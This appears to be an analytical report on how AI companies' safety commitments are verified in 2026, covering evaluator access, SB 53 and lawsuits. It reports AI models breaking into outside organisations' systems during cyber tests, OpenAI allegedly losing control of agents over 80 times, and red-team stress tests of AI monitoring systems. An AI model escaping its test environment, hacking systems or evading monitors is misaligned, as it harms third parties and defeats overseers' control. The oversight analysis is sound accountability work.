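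Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. It had managed to reach two of these organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

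A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had reassigned about 150 product engineers to a company-wide security drive that spring, but the drive had missed tests run by outside partners. Anthropic has since added monitors that can stop a test in progress and asks partners to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

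Both companies signed the White House accord in September, so a repeat of either incident would now appear to break an explicit public commitment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

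*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers broke clear policies, but it hasn't said what they shared.

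Both accounts concern how staff handled sensitive information, and Korbak may be accurately describing what OpenAI considers a breach of policy. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and the material, and to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who shares details that would help an attacker, and it may be unable to describe those details publicly. It could still let an independent reviewer see them and publish a conclusion.

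The dismissals may discourage disclosure even if they were justified. Employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that they can lose their jobs over how they do it, but not what the three did wrong, so the safest course for them is to share less. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

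A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him he was fired instead of warned because of a memo he wrote about its security.

### Protection for staff who speak up

In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees weren't regulated. The compute pledge is an example, since denying chips to a safety team breaks no obvious law. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred risk-related criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators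 and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI board members led the committee, so both routes kept complaints within the company.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe their company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated the law. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, it can also protect these employees when they report a breach of a framework. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

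The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so the conversations that Korbak says led to his dismissal aren't clearly protected. The protection may also leave out an engineer who notices that a filter is off but isn't responsible for safety, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

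Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who think the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. It updated the policy internally in February 2026, adding more ways to report and a way to ask informal questions about possible violations, and published it in March. Outsiders can read the policy but can't tell whether anyone uses it. An annual count of reports, including how many Anthropic upheld, would help show this without identifying anyone.

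### Why candid companies look worse

After Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters, The Next Web put the gap in its headline but noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have no such gaps, may never have looked for them, or may have found them and not disclosed them.

Counting disclosed failures can make a company with more failures look safer. If one company has ten serious failures and discloses eight, while another has twenty and discloses two, the second has twice as many failures but a quarter as many disclosures. Trackers that reward published evidence can correct for some of this, but they usually reward companies for describing their safeguards, which a company can do without admitting that any of them failed.

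Mowshowitz avoids this error in reading the August risk report. He had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, and hadn't expected it to disclose them all, so the report moderately improved his view of the company. But he said this held only if Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review the misalignment section of the company's report. Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed the objection and called Claude's criticisms fair. Because Anthropic published the review, readers know that at least one important incident is missing from the report. However, a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and the incident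 stayed redacted.

The simplest remedy is to ask every company whether its filters ran on contractors' conversations, how many test runs it searched for unintended internet access, and what it found. Anthropic's report of three incidents is much more informative because readers also know that it searched 141,006 runs. If a rival said it had searched and found nothing, a leak or an audit could later prove that false. If it refused to answer, readers would at least know that it had refused.

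Failures that outsiders discover independently can also help show how many a company has not disclosed. Suppose outsiders find five failures at a company, four of which it had already disclosed. That suggests a disclosure rate of about 80 percent, so if the company has disclosed eight failures in all, the true total is probably around ten. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. For AI companies, the estimate would be rough because the numbers are small. It would also make companies look more candid than they are, because the largest failures are the easiest for both the company and outsiders to find.

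How much credit a company deserves also depends on whether it had a choice about disclosing. Anthropic could probably have kept the classifier gap secret forever. OpenAI might have been found out anyway, because the victim of the Hugging Face break-in had already gone public and was investigating when OpenAI identified its models as the source. But OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making the connection, and this helped others too. Anthropic started its own search two days later and found break-ins that neither it nor the victims it reached had noticed.

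## Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can choose what to look for if the company lets it in, whereas a leak shows outsiders only what the leaker happened to know. But the evaluator's findings depend on what the company shows it, and whoever controls the report can limit what the public learns.

### Testing by governments

The Bletchley statement of November 2023 gave no government a right of access to any particular model, and by the following April most of the major developers had reportedly not let the UK institute test their models before release. Governments then turned to agreements with individual companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.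 In July 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government and promised to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memorandum is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding.

Some of the resulting tests are easy to confirm. For two models, companies and governments did what they had described at Bletchley. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They published reports on both, covering the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

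Published tests can't show that a company gave the government all of its major models. To check that, an outsider would need a list of every major model, with the date the government received it and the date the company released it. The framework that the US government and the companies agreed on in August 2026 doesn't help, because its text is private and outsiders don't know which models it covers.

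Some of the record comes from independent evaluators. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of some of its work, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published that September. A company's statement that unnamed outsiders tested its model is much weaker evidence, because readers don't know whom to ask about it, whereas a named evaluator can contradict the company.

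Even a confirmed test before release may come too late for some dangers. A company can use a model internally for weeks before selling it. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. The July 2026 break-ins happened during testing. To check what companies do with unreleased models, evaluators need more than a few days of access just before launch.

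### Four levels of access

The levels in this table overlap in practice, and an evaluator with one kind of access often has the ones above it too.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can verify | What it can't verify | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, or weights that anyone can download | What the released model can do, and whether its safeguards are easy to get past | What the company knew before release, or how it uses unreleased models | The evaluator |
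| Early model | A model before release, sometimes with its safeguards off or its written reasoning visible | Whether that version has a dangerous ability | Whether the company acts on the result, or changes the model afterwards | Depends on the contract; some companies have required approval |
| Internal documents | Unredacted reports, test data, written answers and interviews | Whether published claims match the company's own evidence | Whether the company left out evidence | Depends on the contract; the company can usually redact |
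| Staff-like access | Internal tools and systems, and regular contact with staff | Whether safeguards run in practice, including where nobody thought to look | Anything outside its permissions, or that staff deliberately hide | Depends on the contract; METR can publish its findings on Anthropic, with redactions |

Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters shows how much the level of access matters. Someone testing Claude through the public interface would have found the filters working, because the gap affected only the platforms that contractors used. Testing an early model wouldn't have revealed the gap either. Internal documents might have been misleading, since Anthropic didn't know the filters were off when it wrote its February 2026 risk report. An evaluator with staff-like access could have found the gap by sending a forbidden question through a contractor's account,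 but only if it had thought to run that test.

Other promises can be checked from documents, without access to a model. For example, an accountant could check OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge against the company's computing records.

An evaluator may also get deep access for a short time or for a narrow purpose. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI planned to have them on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could study records of what the model had done, but they couldn't test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

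### Publication vetoes

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that previous arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluations to companies for "review and approval". A company could therefore block publication by refusing to approve a report. For example, METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

When companies can veto publication, even favourable reports become less informative. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports, six reassuring and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. The public then sees six reassuring reports out of eight, or 75 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent. Readers would overestimate how often evaluators reach reassuring conclusions, even if every published report were accurate.

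Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can describe what the company removed. After the GPT-5 report was published, METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions. An assurance checklist is a set of questions about facts the evaluator can't test for itself, such as how a company trained its model, and it is only as reliable as the company's answers.

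METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and early 2026 also took place under a veto, though Anthropic gave it a good deal to read. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 might secretly work against people, the company supplied:

- the unredacted risk report and a draft of an internal team's criticism of it;
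- sample data from its tests of the model's alignment;
- the internal evidence it had used to rule that the model was below its next threshold for autonomy;
- written and spoken answers to follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, but it published the questions. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's risk report. METR assessed whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them were relevant to its disagreements with the company. It found the redactions justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic mentioned in the final public version that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, but it kept the estimate private.

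The review changed Anthropic's report in other ways before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor problems and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms. Such corrections are a good reason to have a reviewer, but they also mean that the published review understates how many faults METR found in the original argument.

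The reviews of early 2026 handled this better. In March, METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as first released and another of a corrected draft, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same for its research-automation review in May, in which it criticised Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to suppress unwelcome findings there, although readers can't know whether it would have suppressed worse ones. METR also warned after the 2025 review that its practices wouldn't work against a developer trying to game them.

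### The four-company pilot

METR loosened the companies' control over publication in a pilot exercise in early 2026. The exercise assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. Each company then approved which private facts METR could disclose, and METR published a report covering all four in May.

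None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR disclosed that the companies had other ways to protect themselves. Any of them could leave the pilot without the public knowing, until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether only four companies took part or whether a fifth left after seeing a draft of its confidential report. The companies could also remove or anonymise private information. METR flagged this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some colourful supporting details were removed without a note.

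METR also moderated its own report to protect its relationships with the companies. It had a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Omitting such claims is ordinary good editing, but METR wrote that its working relationships had influenced these choices, so it wasn't entirely free to write what it liked even though the companies had no formal veto. The missing comparisons make it harder to find out which company keeps its promises best.

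### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic kept the promise quickly, at least in starting the arrangement, and METR's published work confirms that its staff were at Anthropic.

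*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. It does not pay METR but gives it free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

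METR can disclose whether Anthropic has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material, so readers can at least learn whether anything was cut. In the four-company pilot, readers had to assume that METR would mention a cut if it mattered enough.

Anthropic said it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, but can't publish everything they would need. Some of the information could help people with bad intentions, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can publish a reasoned conclusion instead. The company named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

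Deeper access creates a security risk because it makes an evaluator's systems worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March to the account it uses for public models, and had probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Having the team work on Anthropic's equipment probably reduces this risk, though it also leaves Anthropic in control of the machines its evaluators use.

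### What the public learned in November

The first major result was METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

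METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and they reached a wide audience. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, led with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

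There was a serious reason for the cuts. If METR had published a method that made Anthropic's research faster, rivals could have copied it, and the report would have added to the acceleration it warned about. The cuts also benefit Anthropic by protecting its lead over competitors, whether or not anyone else benefits. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive shaped the cuts without seeing the removed material.

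To show readers where the gaps were, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and described the other significant cuts where they occurred in the text. These disclosures were limited because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

The gaps matter more here than they would in a report with a clear answer. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Honest evaluators could disagree about such evidence more easily than about a signed memo admitting that a safeguard was off. Readers can't see the evidence, so they can't judge whether METR weighed it well.

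Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers have to choose between these explanations without most of the evidence METR found most useful.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had raised a broader version of this problem in September. Cotra wrote it in a personal capacity while working at METR. Cotra thinks outsiders can do valuable work verifying commitments and auditing companies, but worries that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the discussion. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and companies don't usually make claims about this that are precise enough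 to confirm or refute. If evaluators rely on private judgment, other researchers can't correct their mistakes or develop better standards from their work.

Cotra's argument applies less to simpler promises. An evaluator can confirm that a filter was running in June or that a team received its chips without any new science, and the public can accept a yes or no from someone it trusts. A trusted evaluator's verdict on a model's danger is a poor substitute for the evidence, but it is still much better than a company's unsupported word. METR's access is the only reason the public knows that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less confident than the public one.

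### Following through on the accord

Ten weeks after the White House accord of 29 September 2026, some signatories that build frontier models had made much more progress than others on its pledge of an independent auditor or evaluator.

| Company | Access for METR before the accord | Known steps since signing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviews of risk reports, pre-release tests, the four-company pilot | Staff-like access for METR; two reviews and the research assessment published; two other evaluators named |
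| OpenAI | Pre-release tests, the four-company pilot, the Hugging Face investigation | Results published from a three-week test of its internal monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | The four-company pilot | None apparent |
| Meta | The four-company pilot | None apparent |
| xAI | None known | None apparent |

Anthropic has done the most, and it explicitly linked METR's access to the accord. But having an evaluator on site doesn't mean that every control gets checked. In its publications since the signing, METR has examined Anthropic's arguments about risk and the speed of the company's research. METR came closest to auditing controls in March, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

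OpenAI allowed a similar exercise. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own models, and had found new vulnerabilities. This is very close to what the accord asks an evaluator to do. But the report came only 23 days after the signing, so the test almost certainly started before it. The test is therefore weak evidence that the accord changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI has not announced an arrangement as open-ended as Anthropic's, and its dismissal of three safety researchers may make its staff more cautious with any evaluator it invites.

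Google DeepMind and Meta both let METR study their internal models in the pilot, so neither can easily argue that outside access is impractical. Neither appears to have publicly named an evaluator for the accord. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on risk assessments, but not xAI. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could each have hired another evaluator privately, since the accord doesn't appear to require an announcement.

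These companies haven't broken the pledge, because it had no deadline. After ten weeks, it would be reasonable progress for a company to announce that it had begun talks with a named evaluator. Mascellino reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. At an early meeting, they could agree on a deadline for each company to name its evaluator.

### Whether an invited evaluator can be independent

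Some critics think the Anthropic arrangement is worse than useless because it looks like oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave, and METR can't order the company to do anything. METR's account of the pilot shows how this can affect an evaluator even when nobody makes a threat. Anthropic did make the arrangement harder to end by announcing METR's access publicly. If the six evaluators lost their passes, journalists would ask why. A company that left the four-company pilot faced no such questions. But the risk of embarrassment protects access much less than a law would, and only while the public is paying attention.

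Gyges' objection about staffing is also strong. METR told journalists that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and it would need 30 to put six people into each of the five AI developers that signed the accord. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and unable to keep up with all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

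More funding may relieve some of this, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But new evaluators need time to learn how a frontier model works, how a test of it can go wrong, and how to question the engineers who built it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Governments and other firms could share the work, particularly the parts that need ordinary auditing skills more than research experience. Six people can also learn a lot by checking well-chosen samples, as financial auditors do.

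The hardest objection to answer is that the company chooses its evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received through a programme at RAND, a research organisation. A foundation whose main funders are Anthropic investors had financed the programme. Gyges suspects the foundation always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

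METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. The free tokens are worth money, but METR uses them for its evaluation work. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, which is small compared with its donations. Its record is stronger evidence that it isn't just trying to please Anthropic. METR has publicly reported that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that the evidence in a risk report didn't support the report's conclusion, and that a threshold might already have been crossed when the company implied otherwise.

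But a good record can't show how METR will behave if a finding threatens a major launch, or which reviewer Anthropic would choose after a serious dispute. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. That takes the decision away from the executives whose work is under review, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

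Amodei defended embedded evaluators partly by comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges calls the comparison a lie, because bank supervisors work for the state and can trigger penalties that METR can't. The comparison does fail on power, since a bank can't send its examiners away and its regulator can order it to change what it does. It is more convincing as a claim about what evaluators can learn. Someone in the building every week hears about problems before they reach a report, and can ask to see a system working instead of reading a description of it.

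Banking also shows that payment isn't the decisive issue. National banks in the United States pay the fees that fund their main federal supervisor, yet they can't dismiss an examiner for an unwelcome finding. METR receives no fee and has no such protection. It does have the advantage that it can tell the public its conclusions, even when it has to leave out much of the reasoning behind them. A bank examiner's findings about a particular bank are usually confidential by law.

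## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Until 2026, nobody who checked an American AI company's safety framework had legal power like a bank examiner's. SB 53 partly changed that in California. The law sets almost no safety standards of its own, but it requires each large developer to follow the framework it publishes.

With this approach, legislators don't have to choose tests and thresholds while the science is unsettled. A California Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Its success depends on what companies choose to write in their frameworks and whether anyone penalizes them for ignoring it.

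### What SB 53 requires

The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including operations used to refine it later. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The table lists the duties of large developers.

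| Subject | Duty | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models | Review at least once a year | The framework |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification for any material change | Within 30 days | Both |
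| New models | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of deployment | The summary |
| Internal use of models | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Nothing directly |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
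| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Always | The statements |

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over these duties, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. A watchdog that finds a breach can publicise it or complain to the attorney general.

SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. The company has to give a reason, but the reason doesn't have to be convincing, and the company can publish the new version up to a month after making the change. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter. But the law does make silent changes risky. If a company now left a material change off its list of revisions, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would probably have to publish a justification.

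Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction hid something embarrassing.

The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

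Under these definitions, SB 53 didn't apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was serious but killed nobody. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53. A month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

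### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The main public test of the duty to follow a framework concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and which is its official framework under SB 53. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). It describes tiers of danger from 1 to 3.

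In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in any category to the major models it had released since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Their system cards had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. Midas pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control.

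OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This describes how the two documents relate but doesn't answer the complaint, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its official framework, whichever document its staff consider the foundation.

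The wording of that framework helps OpenAI more, because OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and never promised to publish a tier for every model in every category. The allegation is also stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | Does the framework define tiers? | Overlap with the Preparedness Framework | Strength of the complaint |
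|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Tier 3 has almost the same definition as "Critical" | Weak for Astra, which OpenAI publicly rated Critical |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | For biological and chemical weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely match "High" and "Critical" | Weak wherever OpenAI published the older rating |
| Harmful manipulation | No | None | Weak, because there was no tier to assign |
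| Loss of control | Yes, but most of them are "exploratory" | Only on AI self-improvement | Strong |

Readers could work out Astra's cyber tier from its Critical rating, so leaving out the label did little harm, but they had no way to do the same for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it "currently" estimates how severe and probable harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a model. Either OpenAI made the estimate for Astra and should have published a summary by launch, or it didn't do what its framework describes.

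OpenAI could argue that the findings in Astra's system card amount to a summary under another heading. SB 53 allows a company to put the summary inside a larger document, and the card contains relevant evidence, including the finding that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI could also argue that "where appropriate and practicable" applies to the whole estimate and not just to the use of tiers. The preview of GPT-5.6 might fall outside the requirement, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

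The broad accusation that OpenAI broke a promise to assign every model a tier in every category therefore looks weak. The narrower accusation that OpenAI owed the public an account of loss of control is much stronger, though no court has ruled on either.

Midas had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It read the Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

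OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. It had written the rule, interpreted it and concluded that its own model didn't meet the condition. SB 53 allows all of this unless the attorney general challenges it. If the explanation materially changed the rule, OpenAI also had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification, but it didn't have to do anything more if the explanation only clarified what the rule had always meant. When a rule is ambiguous, it is very hard to tell a change from a clarification.

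### Suing over what a company told the public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, two months after the second allegation, but the suit was over the break-ins. His office had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

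The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

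Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't defend what OpenAI told the public. The case will depend on what OpenAI promised about its tests before July and what its staff knew at the time.

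Unfair competition law covers misleading statements about any risk, whereas SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under unfair competition law, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53 leaves these older laws in place, so the attorney general can use either or both. Unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the state could still allege SB 53 violations in a case like this one.

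To prove deception, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead ordinary people about something that mattered to them. A broken promise isn't enough by itself, because the company may have meant it at the time. The case is stronger if the company stopped a practice but kept telling the public that it continued. Deception law is therefore better suited to claims about current practice, such as "we monitor our tests", than to a conditional promise to pause development.

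The suit also shows how hard it can be, even for a state, to get evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. If that is true, a state with the legal power to demand documents can still face a long argument over which ones the company must hand over.

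Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its law against deceptive practices. According to the Associated Press (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe even though it encouraged self-harm and violence. The suit concerns harm to users more than safety frameworks, but a ruling for Florida would make general reassurances about safety riskier for every AI company.

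Other states have so far asked OpenAI for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that did so after the Hugging Face break-in. At the federal level, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it gets an order against the company, and each later breach can cost the company more than $50,000. A first case would therefore probably change what companies say more than it would punish them for past statements.

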